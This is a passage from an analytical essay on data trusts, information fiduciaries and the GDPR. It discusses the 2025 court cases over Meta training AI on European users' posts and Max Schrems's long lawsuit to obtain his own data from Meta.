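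*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known criticism of Balkin's proposal. The directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but a social network does not need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends. Khan and Pozen think most of the harm comes from the company's business model and dominance, and they fear that a promise of loyalty would distract lawmakers from both.

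The argument about shareholders is weaker than it looks. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that corporate law requires directors to obey other laws, so Facebook's directors would have to comply with a statute that obliged the company to be loyal to its users. Asset managers such as BlackRock already have shareholders and also owe fiduciary duties to their clients. Their example also counts against Delacroix and Lawrence, who call the two responsibilities incompatible, because it shows that a company can owe both duties, although it does not show that clients always get the loyalty they are owed.

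In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) likewise maintains that the model is fully consistent with duties to shareholders, and expects it to transform existing business models. Balkin agrees with the critics that it cannot replace competition law, but warns that competition law alone could make some threats to privacy worse. The duties would also "run with the data", so anyone who received the data would owe the same confidentiality, care and loyalty. Balkin proposes that platforms owe these duties to anyone whose data they collect, in exchange for their legal immunity for what users post. That partly answers the objection about people like Ines. But a developer that only scrapes text may have little use for this immunity, and so little reason to accept the bargain.

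How strict the duty should be remains in dispute. Tuch accepts that a very strict duty could cut off some of the companies' income, and thinks this might be desirable. A mild one would leave the advertising model more or less as it is, and Khan and Pozen would then be right to call it a distraction. Solove replies on TeachPrivacy that they took the idea too literally, because the aim was to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them. That is a fair defence, but it leaves unclear what any company would have to stop doing.

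*Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act* (Czarnocki, 2025), a Martens Centre policy brief, brings this debate to Europe with a plan to concentrate regulation on "data power". It would rebuild the GDPR around a duty of loyalty, an idea that the American scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) because existing law had failed to stop companies from exploiting people who trusted them. Under Czarnocki's version, anyone who processes personal data would have to act in the best interests of everybody the processing may affect, and give evidence of doing so. The duty would become stricter as a company's power grew. In return, the EU would repeal the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models but keep its bans and transparency rules.

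This duty would protect the stranger whose job application the hospital's software ranks low, even if the harm came from other people's data. None of Ines's data rights can do that. But a duty of loyalty is hard to apply to job applicants. If 200 people apply for one job, the hospital cannot act in the best interests of each of them, since it will turn 199 down. Czarnocki allows for a weaker standard, under which companies would at least refrain from abuse and harm. That seems workable, but it is closer to the fairness that the GDPR already requires than to a trustee's undivided loyalty. The EU would be replacing specific duties, which companies can check off, with a general one that courts might need years to define.

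An independent trustee avoids the conflict of interest but has only the rights that members can pass on, and lawyers disagree about whether members can pass on any. A duty of loyalty, by contrast, binds the controller, which holds the data.

### Can a trust hold data rights?

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, commissioned a legal report, *Data trusts* (2019), from Queen Mary University of London and two law firms. The report concluded that data is "not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense", and so cannot be the basis of a legal trust. It also raised concerns that trustees would have to ignore the wider public and could not profit from the arrangement, which would put off commercial partners.

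Both sides agree that information is generally not property in English law. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that this does not matter, because a trust holds rights. When a solicitor keeps clients' money in a bank account, the solicitor holds in trust a right to payment from the bank, not particular coins. In the same way, a data trust would hold the rights that people have against controllers.

Other trust lawyers support them on this point. Ben McFarlane, in *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019), explains that courts use the word "property" to answer several different questions. A court that decides Ines cannot sue a stranger for interfering with her data may still find that someone can hold her rights in trust. Lau and colleagues state the principle that any right with economic value can be held in trust, and show how two companies could pool their databases by each giving a trustee a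 right of access to hold in trust.

This seems to be a good answer to the ODI's report, but it does not transfer Ines's rights to a trustee. McFarlane thinks a trust could hold GDPR rights if people can assign them, and calls this "a big 'if'". Delacroix and Lawrence cite a case between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren to show that a right need not be assignable to be held in trust. In that case, the English Court of Appeal accepted a trust over contracts that could not be transferred. But in such a trust the original holder keeps the right and becomes the trustee. Lau and colleagues note that nobody else can hold the right under a contract of personal service. If the same applies to data rights, only Ines could be the trustee of her right of access.

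Some rights, such as the right to vote, are too personal to be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence see no obvious public policy reason to treat data rights this way, but their own argument that data matter because they affect a person's dignity and sense of self suggests one. The more convincing that argument is, the more a data right resembles the right to vote rather than a bank balance.

A trust that serves the public has a further difficulty. English law generally allows a trust for a purpose, rather than for people, only if the purpose is charitable. Lau and colleagues say that useful research can qualify if the results are shared. But the people who benefit from a charitable trust cannot enforce it in court. The attorney general or a charity regulator does so instead. If Ines gave her data to a charitable research trust, she would lose the personal claim against the trustees that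 made trusts attractive.

Most EU countries, including Belgium, have civil law systems in which the English trust did not develop. This makes a data trust harder to set up there, but probably not impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) points to fiduciary obligations in civil law that resemble those of a trust.

Part of the disagreement is over the term "data trust". The ODI now says that its data trusts "are not legal trusts", and in *Data trusts in 2020* it describes an interest in working with organisations that hold data to help them share it responsibly. Delacroix and Lawrence want the people the data is about to have a say, a different aim that may need a different legal form.

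### The gap in Article 80

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets people delegate complaints, court action and, in some countries, compensation claims to a non-profit body, but it does not mention access, erasure or portability, the three rights a data trust depends on. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that people could not delegate these rights to a trustee without new legislation.

Oddly, Ines can appoint someone to sue a company that ignored her access request, but the GDPR gives her no express right to appoint someone to make the request. Nothing in Article 80 forbids her from asking a lawyer to write it for her. But a trust needs standing authority to act for thousands of people, and a rule that controllers must accept that authority without asking each member to confirm it.

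Delacroix and Lawrence think a member state could fill the gap without breaching EU law, because each controller's obligations would stay the same. Companies would face far more requests, but that is a weak reason to stop people from using rights they already have. Delacroix and Lawrence also note that the corporate and contractual structures in the ODI's report would need the same reform, since those too rely on a third party to exercise people's rights.

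Article 80 also limits Delacroix and Lawrence's plan by requiring the body to be non-profit, have objectives in the public interest and be active in data protection. A trust for medical research might meet these requirements, but one that sought the best price for its members' data probably would not, although they want to allow such trusts too.

### A hard case: credit reference agencies

Delacroix and Lawrence test their proposal on credit reference agencies, which collect people's financial records and tell lenders how reliable those people are as borrowers. This is an honest choice, because a trust has very little leverage over these agencies. People need a credit record to get a loan and have almost no influence over how an agency compiles it. The agencies process the data on the legal basis of legitimate interests, so people have no right to data portability and the agencies can usually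 refuse requests for erasure.

Delacroix and Lawrence suggest using the right to information in Article 14 to make the agencies more transparent. This is a modest tool, since the British agencies already publish a notice about how they use and share data. The GDPR contains other rights that a trust could use if its members could delegate them.

| Right | Its force against a credit reference agency | What a trust could do with it |
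|---|---|---|
| Portability (Art. 20) | None, because the agency relies on legitimate interests | Nothing |
| Erasure and objection (Arts 17, 21) | Weak, because the agency's interests usually prevail | Test the agency's reasons in a few strong cases |
| Information (Art. 14) | Applies, though a public notice may satisfy much of it | Press for details that the notice leaves out |
| Access (Art. 15) | Applies to each member's file | Compare thousands of files |
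| Rectification (Art. 16) | Applies to inaccurate entries | Trace repeated errors to their source |
| Complaint (Art. 77) | Applies, and members can delegate it | Bring one well-documented case for many people |

Access is probably the most valuable of these. Suppose a trust obtains the files of 20,000 members and finds that 600 of them wrongly show a missed payment, all reported by the same bank. Each of the 600 members would have seen one annoying mistake, but the trustees can see a fault in the bank's system and take it to the agency, the supervisory authority or a newspaper.

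The trustees still cannot credibly threaten to withdraw the members' records, because even if they managed it, lenders would turn the members down long before the agency noticed any loss. Delacroix and Lawrence hope that trusts would make people's voices better heard when agencies draft their terms, but an agency that does not need anyone's agreement can hear objections without changing its terms. In this example, a trust would reduce the inequality in information and make enforcement easier, but most of the inequality in bargaining power would remain.

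They also mention Equifax, an agency that received the maximum British fine of £500,000 after the theft of more than 140 million people's data from its American parent company. They argue that the fine came too late to protect anyone. They are right, but the rights in the table would not have let a trust inspect the company's security before the theft.

### Who would join, and who would watch the trustees?

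Few people may want to join a data trust. Delacroix and Lawrence recognise that many do not know how much data companies collect about them, and that trusts could help only those who are well informed. They consider making large controllers tell people about trusts. A bolder option is to assign everyone who has not chosen a trust to a publicly funded default one, much as some countries automatically enrol workers in a pension. People could opt out at any time, and would get regular reminders that other trusts exist.

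A default would solve the problem of numbers, but it would weaken the argument for trusts. The legitimate interests basis lets a developer treat Ines's silence as permission to use her post, and the trustees of a default trust would treat it as permission to bargain over the post. The trustees would owe her loyalty, which is an improvement, but they would have to guess what she wanted. A single default for millions of people also looks a lot like the "one size fits all" regulation that trusts were supposed to correct. Delacroix and Lawrence urge great caution about the paternalism of such a scheme, and would want regular reviews of whether the default terms served the people assigned to it.

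Leaving a trust may be harder than joining one. A smart speaker in a shared kitchen records everyone who talks near it, so it is unclear which data a departing member can take away. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that controllers already face this question and that each trust can set its own rules. That may be enough for stored records, but if the trustees have already licensed the data to a developer, switching to a stricter trust cannot undo what the developer has learned from it. Switching therefore protects a member's future data better than their past data.

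A data trust may be unable to pay for its trustees' mistakes. If a trust of 30,000 people charges each member €10 a year, it has €300,000 a year to spend. If careless security then costs each member €100, the trust owes €3 million. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that strict duties mean little if the trustee cannot pay. They consider liability insurance and public funding like that for doctors, without settling on either. Insurance seems necessary, but its cost would make trusts harder to found, and ease of founding them is one of the four conditions Delacroix and Lawrence set.

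A successful trust would also be powerful. Its trustees would know what hundreds of controllers held about its members, and people who have no time to monitor a data broker may not monitor a trustee either. Members would have better safeguards than they have against an ordinary company, since trustees owe them loyalty and must justify their conduct, and members would have one organisation to watch instead of hundreds. Delacroix and Lawrence would allow a trust's terms to require constant consultation with members, as in a cooperative, and raise the idea of a regulator that sets training requirements and a code of conduct for trustees. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* describes "civic data trusts", which replace the single trustee with a broader system of governance. More consultation would, however, take up some of the time the trust was meant to save members.

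The hardest objection concerns data externalities. Even if Ines's trustees withhold her data, data from nurses outside the trust can reveal much of what she wanted to keep private. Those nurses might belong to a rival trust that views the risk differently and sells their data for a good price, as Delacroix and Lawrence would allow. Having many competing trusts gives people more choice, but it also lets a controller start with whichever trust asks for least and then offer the others very little.

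Delacroix and Lawrence do not claim to have solved the problem of data that concern several people. For genetic data, they suggest family trusts, in which a person entrusts their genome to trustees for the benefit of their children or other relatives. That works for a small group whose members know one another, but not for nurses who have never met. To stop one trust from undercutting the rest, the trusts would need common rules on certain uses of data. If the trusts could not agree on these rules, lawmakers would have to impose them, as Delacroix and Lawrence already expect for some health data.

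## Meta's use of European posts to train AI

When Meta decided to train its AI on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users, those users had the GDPR, a supervisory authority in Dublin, and a few consumer and privacy groups willing to go to court, but no trustee to bargain for them. Between May and August 2025, courts in Cologne, Amsterdam and Schleswig issued provisional rulings with three different outcomes.

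### From the first notice to the first day of training

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead authority, about its plans in March 2024. It emailed users in June about a new privacy policy that would apply from the 26th. In *AI hot mess*, the German law professor Pesch calls the email cryptic and says that only people who followed its links through several documents could find out that Meta wanted to use their content for AI without asking for consent.

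On 6 June the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, announced complaints in 11 countries. It objected that the policy covered non-public as well as public data. It asked the authorities to use Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority impose urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. Meta replied that it would use only public content and leave out minors. Days later it paused the plan at the Irish authority's request, and said it was disappointed. Kelly and O'Shea note that the authority did not need to use section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it ask a court to suspend processing.

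The Irish authority then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, its first request of this kind (Simmons & Simmons, *DPC 2024 Annual Report*). The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024.

On 14 April 2025, Meta restarted its plans to train AI on European users' data. It would now use adults' public posts and comments and people's exchanges with its AI assistant. Users had until 26 May to object, according to the German law firm Loschelder (2025). The consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. Heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the association acted quickly because data are hard to remove from an AI system once they have gone in.

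The court set its hearing for 22 May. The night before, the Irish authority announced in a one-page statement that Meta had adopted "significant measures and improvements" on its recommendation and could go ahead. The court rejected the application on 23 May, and Meta began training on 27 May.

The Hamburg authority, which supervises Meta's German office, had meanwhile started an urgent procedure. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it intended to stop Meta from training on data from people in Germany for at least three months. At the hearing, its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, abandoned his earlier view that language models contain no personal data. After the ruling, he dropped the procedure to keep the European position consistent.

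### The three-part test in Cologne

Meta relied on legitimate interests, so it had to pass the test of purpose, necessity and balance. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 explains how to apply each part to AI models. The EDPB accepted that a developer can pass the test, but left national authorities to decide whether a particular company does.

The EDPB considers an interest legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative, and it gives developing a conversational assistant as one example. The Cologne court readily accepted Meta's economic interest in building and selling such an assistant. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) adds that the judges valued the aim of reflecting Europe's languages and cultures. The article warmly defends the ruling, and Freshfields, a commercial law firm, labels the article as attorney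 advertising.

Pesch thinks the court misunderstood what Meta was building. The judgment does not mention Llama, Meta's general-purpose model, which other developers can build into their own products. Personal data are less likely to leak from a transcription feature inside Instagram than from a model that researchers and companies can query freely. A court that pictures only a chat assistant will therefore underestimate the risks.

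To show that using the posts was necessary, Meta had to prove only that no milder method would work equally well, not that there was no other way to build an assistant. Meta told the court that it had considered synthetic data, meaning text produced by a computer, and found it less suitable. The judges believed this, according to Taylor Wessing's summary of the written reasons. Rouse reports that they also accepted that Meta could not practically anonymise so much text.

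Schrems had proposed the simpler alternative of asking users for consent. Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI* quotes his estimate that Meta had about 400 million users in Europe and that consent from 10% of them would be plenty. Those 40 million people would surely write enough German or French to teach a model either language. But under the test, an alternative must be *equally* effective, which helps the controller a great deal. In a country with 300,000 users, a 10% consent rate leaves 30,000 people, many of whom rarely post. If the purpose is to reflect every European language and culture, less data will nearly always serve it less well, so a controller can make almost any amount of data necessary by describing its purpose ambitiously enough.

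Nobody outside Meta could check how much worse the smaller dataset would have been. Pesch doubts that even Meta knew whether social media posts would substantially improve Llama. A stricter court could have asked for an experiment on a small model before accepting that Meta needed everyone's posts.

### Weighing the interests

The third part of the test mattered most. The EDPB tells authorities to consider what kind of data the developer uses, how that use could affect people, and whether they could reasonably expect it. Measures that reduce the risk can tip the balance in the developer's favour. A summary on Mondaq lists several, including masking personal data, waiting a reasonable time between collecting and using data, and letting people opt out unconditionally. The EDPB counts only measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Offering the ordinary right to object under Article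 21 therefore doesn't count, but an opt-out that requires no reasons can, because Article 21 lets a controller insist on grounds relating to the person's situation.

Freshfields and Taylor Wessing describe the safeguards on which the court relied. Most of the limits in the last column come from Pesch.

| Safeguard | Why it counted in Meta's favour | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public content only | Anyone could already read it, so a model that repeated it would do less harm | Exchanges with Meta's AI need not be public |
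| Removal of direct identifiers, such as phone and credit card numbers | Readers of the output are less likely to recognise anyone | Some of the remaining text is still personal data, as the court accepted |
| Unstructured text broken into small units | The dataset is not organised around individuals | Researchers have extracted training text from several models, including versions of Llama |
| Adults' accounts only | Children need more protection | Children who gave a false age have adult accounts |
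| Objection form and six weeks' notice | An average user could object without technical difficulty | The form does not cover everything about a person |
| Visibility settings | Users could hide posts before training began | They cannot hide what others post about them |

The argument that the posts were already public is reasonable for a restaurant review, but less so for a remark that its author expected a few dozen people to read and then forget. Suppose Ines wrote about her back trouble on her public Instagram account in 2019. Strangers could have found the post, but hardly any would have looked for it. Removing her name helps, but if the post mentions that she is a night nurse at a named hospital, it may still identify her to colleagues.

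She also could not have expected in 2019 that Meta would use the post to train a language model. The court held that users could expect this for anything they posted from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had given in its email. This seems generous to Meta, which had put the plan on hold by then. The EDPB had warned that a mention in a privacy policy does not by itself create a reasonable expectation, and Taylor Wessing reads the judgment as similarly cautious. For older posts, the case for Meta rests mainly on users' chance to object, so much depends on how well the objection form works.

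Taylor Wessing, which advises companies, says the ruling is no "free pass". Another developer would have to state its own purpose, test its own alternatives and offer comparable safeguards. A company that scrapes a forum where it has no account holders to notify would find it especially hard to offer those safeguards.

### Sensitive data and the Digital Markets Act

Ines's post is about her health, so Article 9 applies as well. The court divided such data into two groups. The first was information users had published about themselves. The court held that they had "manifestly made public" this data, so an exception in Article 9 allowed its use. This reading follows the wording of the law fairly closely, although someone who never changed a default setting may not have meant to publish anything.

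The court's treatment of information that users post about other people is much harder to defend. If Ines's colleague Bram posts a photo of her with a caption about her operation, she has not made that information public herself. According to Freshfields, the judges drew on the EU Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on Google's search engine and held that Article 9 does not apply until the person asks for removal, because the training is not aimed at specific individuals. They also thought that a stricter reading would frustrate the EU's AI Act, whose preamble notes that generative models need large amounts of text. Pesch objects that legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. The objection is strong, because a preamble describing how developers build models does not repeal a prohibition in another law.

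The court's solution also has a practical flaw. It leaves Ines to request removal herself, but Pesch reports that Meta had no procedure for objecting to the use of data posted from someone else's account.

The consumer association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. Article 5(2)(b) forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data from one core service with data from another unless the user consents. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The court read "combine" narrowly, as linking data about the same user across services. On that reading, Meta was not combining Ines's data because it did not match her Facebook posts with her Instagram posts.

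The ordinary meaning of the words allows this reading, but it fits the Act's purpose less well. Pesch argues that lawmakers wanted to stop gatekeepers from turning their stores of personal data into an advantage that newcomers cannot match, and a joint training set may give Meta that advantage whether or not it links the accounts. Freshfields, by contrast, thinks lawmakers were targeting anti-competitive personalisation, which training does not involve.

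They also disagree about a European Commission decision from April 2025, which the court cited in support. Freshfields says the Commission drew the same distinction between linking profiles and using data in bulk. Pesch replies that the decision does not discuss the rule's scope, because it dealt with personalised advertising, where Meta was clearly linking profiles.

### How the court reached its decision

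Judges in urgent proceedings review cases only quickly, and German law compensates for this with formal affirmations, in which a false statement is a crime. The Decoder reported that Meta had sworn under oath that details such as home addresses would stay out of the training data. Pesch argues that two of the statements did not meet the legal requirements, because one by a Meta manager carried only an informal electronic signature and another reached the court as a copy. The association pointed this out at the hearing. Pesch acknowledges that the court could still have considered the statements, but says it should have explained why it trusted them instead of calling them affirmations.

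Pesch also criticises the weight the court gave to the Irish authority's statement, which cited no provision of the GDPR. The judges reportedly said at the hearing that they would probably have to follow it. Courts exist partly to check what authorities do, so deferring to a one-page statement without legal reasoning is hard to justify, even when the court has little time.

The argument about the Digital Markets Act took three of the hearing's six hours. Meta refused to hand over the Commission's still-unpublished decision, citing business secrets. When the judges insisted, it emailed an excerpt of less than two pages. The judges then indicated that Meta's plan clearly broke the Act, but the next day they ruled that it did not.

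Pesch did not attend the hearing and relies on two people who did, one involved on the association's side and the other an independent observer. Their accounts agree, but outsiders cannot check them because the three pages of official minutes record almost nothing of the discussion. Pesch concedes that judges may change their minds after a hearing, and has no direct evidence for the speculation that political pressure explains the reversal. The complaints about the affirmations and the Irish statement do not depend on any theory of motive, and Freshfields does not answer them.

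In its broader defence of the ruling, Freshfields argues that many companies train on personal data without giving anybody a chance to object, and that a general ban would make AI training in Europe practically impossible. The ruling lets training go ahead on condition that people are notified and can object. Pesch partly agrees. Meta announced its plan and offered an objection form, which gave its users more say than its rivals gave theirs. Users of X learned mainly from a viral post that the company was training its model Grok on their tweets, and LinkedIn reportedly began training before it had updated its privacy policy. Meta's openness also let opponents challenge the plan before training started.

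### Schleswig, Amsterdam and the cases still open

SOMI, a Dutch consumer foundation, sought an emergency order from another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. It applied on 27 June 2025, a month after training had begun. The court dismissed the application on 12 August because the matter was not urgent. SOMI had known about the plan since 14 April, and waiting ten weeks to apply weakened its claim to urgency.

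Pesch finds this unconvincing. SOMI was challenging training that had already begun, not a plan, and Meta had kept changing its account of what the training involved. For example, its privacy policy of 27 May referred to information from third parties, which the April announcement had not mentioned. Under the decision, consumer groups that sue before training starts must argue about a system the company has only vaguely described, while those that wait for the details may be too late.

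SOMI lost the case, but *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* (Tar, 2025) reports that court documents pointed to a likely breach of EU privacy law, which Meta denies. SOMI presented the ruling as confirmation of a breach, according to MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025). This overstates the ruling, because the court dismissed the application without ordering Meta to do anything. Still, the court documents weaken any claim that German courts agree the training is lawful.

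One individual had more success on 19 June 2025, when the Amsterdam District Court prohibited Meta from using his data until the court had decided his main case. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* explains that the judges did not rule on the Digital Markets Act or the other legal questions. They found the matter urgent because the exchange of data could not be reversed. The user had also made his objection clear, and Meta had told the Dutch authority that it would respect objections, so the court could not see why Meta was resisting this one. The case number suggests that he first sued in 2023, well before the training plan. He objected to Meta merging his data across its services as well as to AI training, and argued that an opt-out was not enough.

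The Amsterdam court found the case urgent because training is hard to undo, but the Schleswig court decided that this could not make up for the applicant's delay. The Dutch order also placed very little burden on Meta, since it covered only one person's data.

| Proceeding | Result | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| noyb's complaints in 11 countries | Meta paused in June 2024 | noyb again urged authorities to stop the training in mid-2025 |
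| Irish supervision | Statement of 21 May 2025 allowing the training | Assessment of AI training continuing in December 2026 |
| Hamburg's urgent procedure | Dropped on 27 May 2025 | The commissioner still wanted the training stopped |
| Cologne | Injunction refused on 23 May 2025, with no further appeal | Main action possible; the association was undecided in mid-2025 |
| Schleswig | Application dismissed on 12 August 2025 | SOMI promised further legal action |
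| Amsterdam | Order for one user on 19 June 2025 | In force until the court decides the main case |

Fuchs said in Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court* that he was "quite sure" the EU's Court of Justice would eventually settle the matter. He also thought other companies would treat the outcome as permission, because if even Meta could rely on legitimate interests, many smaller developers probably could too.

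Pesch's sources had expected Ireland's Data Protection Commission to open proceedings against Meta in October 2025 at the earliest. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three inquiries announced that year, of which only one, into X, concerns AI training. With Meta, the commission used only what it calls supervision, a voluntary process in which companies show it their plans before launch and it recommends changes. LinkedIn went through the same process. The Legal Wire (2025) reports that LinkedIn narrowed the data it would use, excluded people under 18 and had to report within five months on whether its measures were working.

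### The opt-out in practice

Meta placed its first objection form so deep in the settings that content creators and news outlets published instructions for finding it. The Irish authority later made Meta improve the form, and the Cologne judges found that an average user could complete it easily.

People were still sharing instructions for objecting in October 2026. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes two Instagram users who opened the privacy centre, filled in a form that asked for their reasons, and received an email approving the objection. Cole, an American reporter, tried the same route with connections that made her appear to be in London and then in Belgium. Both times she found separate choices for Meta's AI and for third parties, then an error page with the message that the form was available only in certain regions. Her account was American,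 so these errors do not show that the form fails for Europeans. With an American location the options did not appear at all, which shows that the choice comes from European law.

Meta's request for reasons matters legally. If Meta approves every objection regardless of the reason given, the opt-out is unconditional in practice and should count in Meta's favour, as the EDPB allows. But users who think they need a good reason may give up. Cole's guide wrongly tells readers that the GDPR requires explicit consent. Meta needs an objection form because it does not rely on consent. If a technology reporter can make this mistake, many users probably do too.

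The judges' finding that an average user *could* object doesn't show how many did. The number of objections, which Meta would know, would be a better measure of the safeguard than the layout of the form. The default also has a large effect. Suppose that 5% of Meta's 400 million European users act on a notice, whether it asks them to opt in or opt out, and the rest ignore it. Meta can then use the posts of 380 million people if they have to opt out, but only 20 million if they have to opt in. Users' opinions about AI training could be identical in both cases, so the number who don't opt out is poor evidence that they approve.

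Even a user who objects in time gets limited protection. According to Meta's information page, as Pesch quotes it from September 2025, the company may still train on information about objectors that other people post publicly. Ines can keep her own Instagram posts out of training, but not Bram's photo of her or its caption. She also cannot object to what her hospital posts about her from an institutional account. Her mother, who has never used Facebook, has no account from which to object. Meta also states on the page that it does not train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one member can make that choice for the whole group.

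Objections also affect only future training. A person who first heard of the plan in July 2025 could keep later posts out of later training, but Meta had already been using their earlier posts since May. Objecting in the six weeks before 27 May was therefore more effective than objecting afterwards, so the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse urged users to object as soon as possible.

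### What users gained

The law reduced the inequality in information more than the other inequalities. Meta notified millions of people before training began, whereas X and LinkedIn had not notified their users beforehand. People still knew much less than the regulator. The public got one page, on the night before the Cologne hearing. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with about 180 AI products and services and read thousands of pages of companies' documents.

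Exit improved almost only for account holders who acted in time. Enforcement improved in one respect, because users did not have to depend on the authorities in Dublin. A German association could sue Meta on behalf of all of them in a German court, and IPRspr's *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025) records that the judges confirmed the court's jurisdiction. But the association had about two weeks to get a ruling on a complicated technology, and almost all the evidence came from Meta. Because the association lost, training went ahead before any full trial.

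Users gained no bargaining power, but the Irish authority used its own on their behalf. It obtained real concessions: an 11-month delay, a better form and additional safeguards. In 2025, the company's policy director for the German-speaking countries complained that EU regulation had delayed Meta's most advanced model by six to 18 months. The court had less influence. According to Pesch's sources, the judges suggested that Meta wait another two or three months or start with only one of its platforms, and Meta refused both.

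A more recent episode is stronger evidence of what an authority can do. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several unnamed companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. After talks with the authority, they promised not to. This protects people such as a friend in a group chat who didn't know an agent was reading the messages and whom no objection form would have reached. It also supports the view that controllers' duties can do more for people than individual rights. However, the public can't read the promises and doesn't know which companies made them, so it has to trust the authority to enforce them.

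Organised businesses have meanwhile shown what bargaining with Meta can look like. In October 2026 the company announced new commercial terms that would have let it use content from the websites of businesses that advertise or sell through its platforms. Norwegian media companies sued over the use of their journalism (Euronews, *Norwegian media sue Meta over plans to use their journalism for AI*, 2026). According to Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (2026), 180 of them backed the case, a Norwegian court suspended the terms, and the British competition authority said it would investigate. Meta postponed the terms, then narrowed them, and in early November put them on hold for everyone while it consulted "stakeholders". The dispute was not about personal data, and the lawsuit may not have been decisive, because artists and shop owners had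 protested too. But those 180 companies had an association to act for them and content that Meta wanted, which is roughly the position Delacroix and Lawrence hoped a trust would give people like Ines.

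## How Schrems and the Uber and Ola drivers sought their own data

Most people have no association like the Norwegian publishers'. They start with the right under Article 15 to ask a controller what data it holds about them. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that data rights probably achieve less when people use them individually. Two sets of lawsuits provide some evidence on this. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, spent 11 years suing Meta for a copy of his data. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola requested theirs together and planned to pool what they received.

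### Eleven years for one copy

Schrems began asking Facebook for his data in 2011 and sued in Vienna in 2014, four years before the GDPR applied. In 2019 he made a new request under the GDPR. Meta referred him to tools on its site, mainly "Access your information" and "Download your information". He told the courts that he had to open 54 links, which led to more links, and that just loading them took several hours. Meta pointed to its general data policy for an explanation of why it processed his data and which categories of recipients received it.

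The Vienna trial court ruled for Schrems on access in June 2020, and the appeal court did the same that December. Meta appealed again, and the judges suspended the access question while they waited for an EU ruling in another case. The Austrian Supreme Court (2025) gave its final judgment on 26 November 2025. Schrems therefore spent about half of the case's 11 years defending the first ruling on appeal.

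The decisive finding of fact from the trial was that Meta's tools showed Schrems only part of the data it processed about him, the part it considered "relevant and interesting for the user". Meta had no right to make that selection, because Article 15 covers all personal data, including what a controller infers from the data it has collected. The judges also objected that Meta had listed its tools only as examples, so a user who had tried them all still wouldn't know whether there were others.

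The judgment also requires Meta to name the actual recipients of Schrems's data where it can identify them, rather than give only a category such as "advertisers". Meta had given him a list of outside companies that sent it data about him, but had not told him what each company sent. The court thought this inadequate, because whether a transfer is lawful depends largely on what was in it.

noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) and JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* both report that the court rejected Meta's trade secret defence. On access, the judgment deals with a vaguer plea. Meta had argued that full disclosure would infringe the rights and freedoms of others, which the GDPR's preamble says include trade secrets. The judges accepted that a controller may have to weigh such rights for particular pieces of information. But a general reference to them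 could not excuse a company that had simply held back whatever it thought irrelevant.

Meta gave one concrete example. It had temporarily blocked Schrems from the "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature because he clicked on it quickly and repeatedly, and it argued that disclosing those clicks would affect other users' security. The court found nothing in the established facts to support this. A company that identified a real secret and explained the harm of disclosing it might well do better.

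The order covers only Schrems, and the GDPR's normal one-month deadline still applies to everyone else's requests. Some news reports described the ruling as broader. Reuters, for example, reported that Meta must give EU users full access within 14 days of a request. The court left open whether a download tool can ever be enough, because Meta's tools were incomplete anyway. Courts in other EU countries need not follow an Austrian judgment, but this one relies heavily on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which they must follow.

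Meta had to hand over all the data in writing, along with its purposes, recipients and sources, by 31 December 2025. It told the press it was reviewing the ruling. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published the following August, still describes Schrems's access as a future result of the ruling. noyb's October announcement, *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026), repeats what Meta must disclose. Neither reports that he has received the data.

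According to noyb, the litigation cost more than €200,000, and Schrems received the €500 in damages he had asked for. If 400 users with the same complaint had shared a bill of €200,000, damages of €500 each would have covered it. The Supreme Court left the trial court to decide who pays the costs, but few people could risk losing. Schrems is also a trained lawyer who runs an organisation specialising in the GDPR.

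### How often controllers answer in full

Schrems's case is unusually long, but incomplete answers are common. Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, whose 2018 study Delacroix and Lawrence cite, worked with a small group of people in the Netherlands who sent more than a hundred access requests and shared the replies. The study tested the rules that the GDPR replaced, so its figures are out of date. Many organisations broke those rules, and the participants mostly felt that the replies had not made the use of their data transparent. Comparing the replies helped more, because a vague answer is easier to recognise next to a full answer from a similar company.

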